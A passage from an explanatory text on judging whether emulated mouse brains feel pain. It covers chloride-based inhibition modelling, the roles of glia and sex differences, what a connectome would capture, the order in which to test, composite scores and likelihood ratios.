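| −55 mV | 15 mM | Almost none |
| −50 mV | 18 mM | Increase |

Shunting did not preserve inhibition, because a leaky membrane also recharges faster after each spike. When excitation was strong enough to hold the average voltage above the threshold, the faster recharging offset the smaller response to each input.

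More inhibitory input could compensate for a small shift in the chloride reversal potential. At −70 mV, inhibitory inputs arriving half as often as excitatory ones cut firing to about 60 percent of its uninhibited rate. At −60 mV, they had to arrive 1.2 times as often to have the same effect, and at −55 mV even twice as often was not enough. Strong compensation also made the neuron unstable. With four times as many inhibitory as excitatory inputs, a shift from −55 to −50 mV raised firing from 47 to 128 percent of the uninhibited rate. An error of only 3 mM in an emulation's chloride concentration could therefore make an inhibitory synapse act as an excitatory one.

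The chloride concentration inside a neuron also changes with the neuron's activity. In *Efficacy of Synaptic Inhibition Depends on Multiple, Dynamically Interacting Mechanisms*, Doyon, Prescott and colleagues (2011) simulated chloride movement and found that a neuron that keeps firing during inhibition takes in chloride faster, which weakens the inhibition further. If KCC2 removes chloride too slowly, inhibition can collapse. A model with a fixed reversal potential would not reproduce these effects.

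In experiments on rats, *Excitatory neurons are more disinhibited than inhibitory neurons by chloride dysregulation* (Lee, Ratté and Prescott, 2019) found that the same shift weakened the inhibition of excitatory neurons in the dorsal horn more than that of inhibitory neurons.

### Male and female mice

In 2015, Sorge and colleagues reported that the microglial route matters mainly in male mice (reviewed in *Chronic Pain*, 2026). Nerve injury made microglia multiply in both sexes, but drugs that inhibit glia reversed allodynia only in males. Females became just as sensitive, apparently through T cells, a type of immune cell. In mutant females without T cells, the drugs worked as they did in males.

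Later experiments have made this division less clear. *Regulatory T-cells inhibit microglia-induced pain hypersensitivity in female mice* (Kuhn, Vainchtein and colleagues, 2021) found that regulatory T cells, which normally restrain immune responses, limit the effects of microglia in females. *Spinal Microglial TLR7 Activation Drives Hyperalgesia in a Lupus Mouse Model* (2025) cites an experiment in which removing microglia and macrophages abolished hypersensitivity after nerve injury in both sexes. That experiment doesn't show that microglia alone were responsible, because the treatment also removed macrophages near the sensory neurons.

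In *4E-BP1–dependent translation in microglia controls mechanical hypersensitivity in male and female mice*, Lister, Wong and colleagues (2025) deleted a protein that limits protein production, but only in microglia. Uninjured mice of both sexes became more sensitive to touch and pinching, but not to heat. Their microglia also contained more debris from inhibitory synapses, which suggests that the microglia had been engulfing these synapses. In other mice, they restricted protein production in microglia before a nerve injury, and both sexes developed less hypersensitivity. Restricting it from the fourth day after the injury did not reduce the hypersensitivity, so protein production in microglia seems to start the hypersensitivity but not maintain it.

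Researchers also disagree about whether females lose KCC2. The review *Sex-Specific Mechanisms of Central Sensitization* (2026) states that the T-cell route largely bypasses KCC2, but *Ionic Plasticity* describes a 2019 study that found a loss of KCC2 in both sexes. *Divergent Regulation of KCC2 by PACAP and BDNF Underlies Sex Differences in Neuropathic Pain* (Ferland, Bergeron and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a different signaling molecule, PACAP, causes the loss in females. The evidence for this comes from a short conference abstract. If the proposal is right, a modeler could use the same chloride change for both sexes but would need a different trigger for each.

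Some immune cells reduce sensitivity. Midavaine, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Meningeal regulatory T cells inhibit nociception in female mice*, killed more than 90 percent of the regulatory T cells in the membranes around the spinal cord and nearby sensory neurons. Uninjured females became more sensitive to von Frey filaments, but males did not. The cells normally release enkephalin, one of the body's own opioids, which acts on sensory neurons. Increasing the number of these cells relieved hypersensitivity in nerve-injured females. If their ovaries had been removed, this worked only when they received both estrogen and progesterone. Leaving out immune cells could therefore make an emulated female too sensitive when uninjured, even if it also prevented an injury from sensitizing her.

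### Astrocytes, satellite glia and Schwann cells

Astrocytes, another type of glia in the brain and spinal cord, remove the excitatory transmitter glutamate from around synapses. In female mice with lupus, blocking a receptor on microglia improved this removal and made the mice less sensitive to heat. Many neuron-only models remove glutamate at a fixed rate, so they could not reproduce the impaired removal or its improvement.

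Satellite glia lie outside the brain and spinal cord, where they surround the cell bodies of sensory neurons. After an injury they become more strongly connected with one another and release inflammatory substances that change how easily the neurons fire, according to *Glial Activation, Neuroinflammation, and Loss of Neuroprotection in Chronic Pain* (2025). They also pass mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, to sensory neurons through thin tubes. The review *Mitochondria transfer in neurological disorders* (2026) reports that diabetes and chemotherapy impair this transfer.

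Schwann cells wrap the axons in nerves and can supply injured axons with fuel. *Chemotherapy-induced peripheral neuropathy (CIPN)* (2026) suggests that this fuel may limit damage. Typical model neurons never run short of energy, so simulated chemotherapy would not damage their axons unless a modeler programmed the damage.

### What a connectome would record

A connectome made with electron microscopy contains little information about receptors, ion channels or other proteins. The table sorts the main changes in chronic pain by whether such a connectome would show them.

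| Change | Would a connectome capture it? |
|---|---|
| Loss of inhibitory synapses | Yes, though a single scan can't show how many there were before |
| Extra inhibitory synapses that compensate for weaker inhibition | Yes |
| Larger excitatory synapses | Partly, because size is a rough guide to strength |
| More glutamate receptors at existing synapses | Mostly not |
| Less KCC2 and more chloride | No |
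| Damage to perineuronal nets, the mesh around some neurons | Not as part of the wiring |
| Activated microglia and astrocytes | Their shapes may be visible in the images but are not part of the wiring |
| BDNF, cytokines and enkephalin | No |

Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses, can also label proteins. A label for KCC2 would show how much of the pump each neuron had, but not the neuron's chloride concentration, because preserving the tissue destroys the difference in chloride between the inside and outside of the cell.

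### Chronic pain from the scanned animal

If the scanned mouse had chronic pain, its emulation might start out in pain without any simulated injury, depending on where the changes underlying the pain were. A brain-only emulation would lack changes in the dorsal horn, which is in the spinal cord, but it could keep strengthened synapses in pain-related brain regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex.

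Recording only some of the changes could put the emulated mouse in a state that the original never had. In Prescott and colleagues' simulations, a neuron with a reversal potential of −60 mV needed more than twice the usual inhibitory input to fire normally. Suppose an injured mouse had compensated by growing extra inhibitory synapses. A connectome would include the synapses but not the chloride shift. If the modeler set the reversal potential to a healthy −70 mV, the neuron would have too much inhibition, and the emulated mouse might be less sensitive than the original was before its injury.

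Researchers should therefore record the donor animal's sex, injuries, operations and drugs, and test it for pain shortly before the scan. Even a mouse bought for the purpose may be in pain, because recording its neurons for the emulation can require skull surgery. Painkillers can also leave changes in the nervous system. In *Morphine hyperalgesia gated through microglia-mediated disruption of neuronal Cl− homeostasis* (2013), repeated morphine reduced KCC2 in rats and made them more sensitive to pain, and removing spinal microglia reversed the sensitivity.

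An animal's history of stress and its early life also belong in the record. *Low-Dose Interleukin-2 Resolves Stress-Induced Chronic Sensitization Independent of Opioid Receptor Signaling* (2026) reports that repeated stress made the facial skin of mice more sensitive and left them primed to overreact later. *Prenatal alcohol exposure promotes nerve injury-induced pathological pain following morphine treatment* (2025) reports that mice exposed to alcohol before birth had prolonged allodynia when given morphine after a minor nerve injury.

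An emulation may be in pain even if the animal it was copied from was healthy. If a researcher simulates a nerve injury and the emulated mouse never becomes sensitive to touch, the most likely explanation is that the model lacks the cells and molecules that cause sensitization. The injured nerve may still be firing, and the mouse may be in constant pain. In live animals, too, sensitivity to touch can change without other signs of pain changing. In the study by Lister and colleagues, uninjured females became more sensitive to touch without grimacing more, whereas the males did both. Testing whether the emulated mouse prefers a chamber where its nociceptive signals are silenced would be more informative than another von Frey test.

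### Adding glia as slow changes

A modeler may not need to simulate every microglial cell. Prescott and colleagues represented the effect of nerve injury by changing one number, the reversal potential. An emulation could change it gradually:

$$E(t) = -55 - 15\,e^{-t/3}$$

Here *t* is the number of days since the injury. The reversal potential starts at −70 mV and reaches about −66 mV after one day, −60 mV after three and −56 mV after a week. The three-day time constant is only illustrative, and a modeler would have to fit it to recordings from animals of the same sex.

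A more detailed version would instead lower the strength of KCC2 and calculate the chloride concentration as Doyon and colleagues did. Inhibition would then also weaken during heavy firing. Other slow rules could remove inhibitory synapses, add glutamate receptors or slow the removal of glutamate.

The changes should depend on activity in the injured nerve. *A combined activity of peripheral nociceptive and nonnociceptive neurons* (2025) reports that briefly stimulating the sciatic nerve of uninjured mice changed their spinal microglia and made the mice hypersensitive for up to four days. It cites earlier experiments in which stimulating only the faster fibers had no such effect. In other experiments it cites, blocking all signals in an injured nerve prevented chronic pain, but blocking only nociceptors did not. A rule that counts only C-fiber spikes would therefore be too simple. The modeler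 would also need separate rules for starting and maintaining the sensitized state, since treatments that prevent it may not reverse it.

Rules fitted to mice may not work for an emulated macaque. Fisher and colleagues list drugs that act on glia among the treatments that relieved neuropathic pain in rodents but failed in patients.

If a modeler tunes inhibition so that an emulated mouse withdraws its paw from a light touch, researchers need a different sign to test for pain. For example, they could return the reversal potential to −70 mV whenever the mouse entered one of two chambers. If the injured mouse came to prefer that chamber and an uninjured copy did not, the weakened inhibition would be affecting what the mouse sought as well as its reflexes.

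## Combining the signs in one assessment

After a simulated nerve injury, an emulated mouse might limp and avoid the chamber where the injury happened, but keep a relaxed face and run its usual distance each night. An assessor has to decide how much each result counts for or against pain, and whether some of them overlap too much to count as separate evidence.

### Being able to feel and being in pain

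The tests mostly help determine whether an emulation is in pain, assuming it can feel, rather than whether it can feel at all. Researchers learned how reliable each sign is by comparing live animals that were probably in pain with live animals that probably weren't, and they assumed that both groups could feel. Nobody knows how often the signs would appear in an emulation that felt nothing, and only someone who already accepts functionalism can use the argument from analogy to infer feeling from the signs.

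In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) propose that a response is not good evidence that an animal can feel if it also occurs in "S.P.U.D. subjects", meaning spinal cords disconnected from brains, plants and protozoa, decerebrate mammals and birds, and unaware humans. Such subjects can withdraw from a stimulus and react with apparent emotion, and food deprivation or painkillers can change their reactions. A normal response to simulated morphine is therefore not evidence that an emulated mouse can feel. If the assessor already assumes that the mouse can feel, the same response is still useful evidence that its limp comes from pain.

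Flexible learning and trade-offs have some bearing on whether an emulation can feel, at least for a functionalist.

### What each sign needs

The table's "brain only" column is for an emulated brain with nothing attached. The next column is for a brain that also receives noxious signals and drives a body like those of the existing virtual mice and rats, in a habitat with rooms and objects. Each entry in these columns is one of the four results of the six-link check: observable, command only, added part or unavailable.

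| Sign | What it needs | Brain only | With virtual body and habitat | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from heat or pressure | Nociceptors, spinal cord, limb or tail | Unavailable | Added part: spinal cord | Treating a spinal reflex as felt pain |
| Guarding and limping | A body that bears weight | Command only | Added part: controller or spinal cord | Attributing the controller's limp to the brain |
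| Grimace | Brainstem and a movable face | Command only | Added part: face | Treating a face that can't move as relaxed |
| Place avoidance | Plasticity, distinct places, control of movement | Unavailable | Observable if the brain can learn | Testing a brain that can't learn |
| Preference for relief | The same, plus ongoing pain | Unavailable | Observable if the brain can learn | Leaving out the uninjured copy |
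| Trade-offs | A competing need or preference | Unavailable | Observable with light and dark; added part for hunger | Mistaking hunger or weakness for a change in pain |
| Response to a painkiller | The drug's target and another sign to watch | Command only, for some drugs | Added part: simulated drug | Using a drug whose target is missing |
| Self-medication | The same, plus learning | Unavailable | Added part: simulated drug | Mistaking drug reward for relief |
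| Burrowing, nesting, running | Materials, a capable body, a body clock | Unavailable | Added part: wheel or loose material | Having no score from before the injury |
| Calls | Larynx, lungs, breathing rhythm | Command only | Added part: larynx and lungs | Counting only unprompted calls |
| Social responses | A companion or cues from one | Unavailable | Added part: recorded cues or scripted animal | Mistaking the effects of isolation for pain |
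| Heart rate and pupils | Heart, eyes and signals from them | Command only | Added part: organs | Mistaking fear or missing feedback for pain |
| Stress hormones | Pituitary and adrenal glands | Command only | Added part: hormone model | Ignoring the hourly pulses |
| Weight and inflammation | Metabolism and an immune system | Unavailable | Unavailable without separate models | Treating illness as pain |
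| Lasting sensitivity after injury | Glia, immune cells, changes in chloride | Mostly unavailable | Added part: rules for slow changes | Treating a missing mechanism as a painless injury |

An emulated macaque would need a different face from an emulated mouse's, and a different activity in place of burrowing and nesting. Its limp and facial expressions would also be harder to score. There is far less data on how often macaques show these signs with and without pain, so an assessor would have few figures to work with and should not substitute those from mice.

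### The order of work

The assessment should begin with whatever is least likely to hurt the animal:

1. Records: find out which of the six links each sign has, what happened to the donor animal, which edits might suppress pain, and which signs the developers used to tune the model.
2. Passive observation: record an uninjured copy for several simulated days in a furnished habitat, including its outgoing commands. If a simulated injury is needed, compare an injured copy under the same conditions.
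3. Choices the animal can leave: begin by offering a chamber that silences nociceptive signals, which can only take pain away. Then use trade-offs in which the animal can always retreat.
4. Evoked tests: use these only if the answer is still unclear, with the weakest useful stimulus first.

Laboratories already put their tests in a similar order. *Apolipoprotein E Isoform-Dependent Effects on Human Amyloid Precursor Protein/Aβ-Induced Behavioral Alterations* describes a series for mice that began with home-cage activity and nest building and ended with fear learning. *Mice with cisplatin and oxaliplatin-induced painful neuropathy develop distinct early responses* also describes a series that began with the least stressful test, partly to limit the influence of one test on the next, and ended with dipping the tail in water.

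Earlier tests can change the results of later ones enough to matter. *Behavior Testing in Rodents* cites an experiment in which mice that had been through a series of tests reacted sooner on a hot plate than mice that took only the hot plate test. Changing the order of the tests altered the results of some but not others.

Restoring an emulated brain before each test would prevent these effects. Gentle tests should still come first, because every restored copy may suffer and an early answer can make the harsher tests unnecessary.

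The assessor should also decide in advance when to stop a test. In *Comparative Evaluation of Analgesics in a Murine Bile Duct Ligation Model*, researchers killed any mouse that lost more than 25 percent of its weight or scored above 15 on a distress scale with a maximum of 66. An assessor testing an emulation could instead pause the program or silence the nociceptive signals. A weight limit would never stop a test on an emulation without a metabolism, so the limits must use signs the emulation can show.

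### Combined scores in live rodents

Researchers who combine several pain measures in live rodents often find that the measures disagree. In *Comparing the Rat Grimace Scale and a composite behaviour score in rats*, Klune, Larkin and colleagues (2019) filmed 52 rats before and after abdominal surgery, scored their faces, and counted how often each rat writhed, arched its back or staggered. The painkiller buprenorphine reduced both scores. Another painkiller, meloxicam, reduced the behavior count, but rats given it grimaced as much as untreated rats. A laboratory using only one measure would not have found this disagreement. Either meloxicam worked and the grimace scale did not detect the relief, or it didn't work and the behavior count did not detect the remaining pain.

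The best measure also depends on the condition. Leung, Benoit-Biancamano and Pang (2019), in *Performance of behavioral assays*, gave rats a chemical that inflames the colon, then gave it again to some of them after they had recovered. Grimacing increased both times. Burrowing fell below its starting level only the first time, and a count of pain behaviors detected neither episode. Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of a multivariate composite score when evaluating distress of animal models*, found that burrowing and nesting could be more robust than body weight in mice with pancreatic cancer, whereas body weight was highly robust in three other diseases.

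The *RELSA* system combines up to six measures: body weight, burrowing, heart rate, heart rate variability, temperature and activity. For each one, it divides the animal's change from baseline by the largest change seen in a reference group, which was mice recovering from surgery to implant a transmitter. The score combines the resulting weights *w*:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}{n}}$$

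Suppose an emulated mouse can burrow and move about but has no organs. After an injury, its burrowing falls as much as the worst result in the reference group, so *w* is 1, and its activity falls 40 percent as much, so *w* is 0.4. The score is √(1.16 / 2), or 0.76, which is in the third of the system's four severity levels. If the assessor entered the four missing measures as zeros, the score would be √(1.16 / 6), or 0.44, which is in the second level. The system uses only the available measures, so the assessor should leave heart measures blank for an animal without a heart.

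The score measures distress in general. Mice that had colitis and also spent an hour a day in a narrow tube scored higher than mice with colitis alone, though confinement isn't necessarily painful.

A combined score can also count one problem several times. *Experimenter familiarization is a crucial prerequisite for assessing behavioral outcomes* applied the system to nerve-injured mice using nine measures. Five of these measured gait, including the three that contributed most to the injured mice's score. Mogil and colleagues found that gait changes after this kind of operation may come from muscle weakness, in which case much of the score would not reflect pain.

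### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio shows how much a single result should change the assessor's mind. It is the probability of the result if the animal is in pain, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result if in pain})}{P(\text{result if not in pain})}$$

Multiplying the odds of pain before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterward. Odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4, equal a probability of 20 percent. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains.

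Suppose that a grimace appears in 70 percent of mice in a certain kind of pain (the sign's sensitivity) and in 10 percent of mice that are not in pain (its false positive rate). If an emulated mouse with a working face grimaces, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.10, or 7, so the odds of pain rise sevenfold. If it doesn't grimace, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.90, or one third, so the odds fall to a third.

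An emulation without a face never grimaces, whether or not it is in pain, so the likelihood ratio for a missing grimace is 1 / 1 and its absence is no evidence. A grimace on a virtual face that always looks pained is no evidence either, for the same reason. If a stiff virtual face showed a grimace in only 20 percent of mice in pain and 3 percent of the others, a missing grimace would have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.97, or 0.82, and would hardly change the odds of pain.

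When the effector works, some absent signs are also stronger evidence against pain than others. *Validation of the UNESP-Botucatu pig composite acute pain scale (UPAPS)* reports that 98 percent of scores after surgery showed abnormal posture but only 31 percent showed abnormal appetite. Before surgery, none showed either. Normal posture therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.02, which is strong evidence against pain, while normal appetite has a ratio of 0.69.

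The best-known figures for rats' faces come from *Psychometric Assessment of the Rat Grimace Scale* (Oliver, De Rantere and colleagues, 2014), which is also the source of the 0.67 threshold for considering a painkiller. Scores above the threshold had a sensitivity of 84.6 percent and a false positive rate of 11.4 percent, which gives likelihood ratios of 7.4 for a high score and 0.17 for a low one. But the researchers had no independent way to know which rats were in pain, so they compared the scores with the judgments of five experts who sorted the same 87 pictures into "pain" and "no pain". The ratios therefore measure how well two ways of reading a face agree.

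*Can grimace scales estimate the pain status in horses and mice* used a better standard, whether the animal had just had surgery. Its best formula for combining the facial features classified more than 70 percent of cases correctly. If the formula were right for exactly 70 percent of the animals in pain and 70 percent of the others, a positive result would have a ratio of only 2.3. An assessor who used 7.4 for an emulated rat would probably be overconfident, even if the rat's virtual face were perfect.

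### Signs that share a cause

In an invented case, an assessor uses the records and passive observation to put the odds that an emulated mouse is in pain at 0.25, assuming that it can feel pain. The mouse then avoids a chamber where its paw was heated, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. In another test, it gives up more milk than an uninjured copy does to stay off a warm floor, a result with a likelihood ratio of 4.

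If the two tests are independent, the assessor can multiply the ratios. The odds become 0.25 × 3.5 × 4, or 3.5, a probability of 78 percent. Independence here means that one test's result doesn't help predict the other's, either among mice in pain or among mice not in pain.

Both results might instead reflect a single process. For example, if the mouse were afraid of warm surfaces but not in pain, fear could make it both avoid the chamber and refuse the milk. A cautious assessor would then count only the stronger result. The odds would be 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50 percent.

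Medical tests show how large the error from assuming independence can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 9.1 on the first test and 9.4 on the second, so two positives would have a ratio of about 85 if the tests were independent. But 8 of the 10 patients with cancer and 63 of the 1,299 without it tested positive twice, which gives a ratio of 16.5. The second positive multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.8 instead of 9.4, because false alarms tended to recur in the same people. The figures are imprecise because only ten patients had cancer, but the difference is too large to ignore.

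Klune and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.36) between grimacing and the behavior count, but they pooled rats before and after surgery, with and without painkillers. The result therefore doesn't show that the two signs are independent. The assessor needs to know how they are related among animals in pain and, separately, among animals not in pain.

Emulation makes it easier to study whether two pain tests give independent evidence. A researcher could run both tests on many injured and uninjured copies of an emulated animal, starting from slightly different brain states, and calculate the correlation between the results within each group. They could also silence a brain region involved in fear and see whether both results disappear together. But the copies all come from one brain, so they can't replace a sample of different animals, and they would all share any modeling error. If such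 an error produced a wrong result, testing more copies would make that result look more certain without correcting it.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* suggests that symptoms reflecting different aspects of a disease may be close to independent. In an emulated mouse, a preference for relief and a command to grimace would probably be closer to independent than the results of two tests that both use a hot floor.

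The odds in the invented case apply only if the mouse can feel pain. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it can. The probability that it is in pain is then 0.40 × 0.78, or 31 percent, if the tests are independent, and 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 percent, if they are not. Sandberg's principle amounts to treating the 40 percent as 100 percent when deciding how to treat the mouse. The assessor should report the probability that the mouse can feel pain and the probability that it is in pain if it can, as well as their product, because a low product could mean that the mouse is probably unhurt or only that nobody knows whether it can feel pain. More pain tests might help show whether the mouse is hurt, but they would do little to settle whether it can feel pain.
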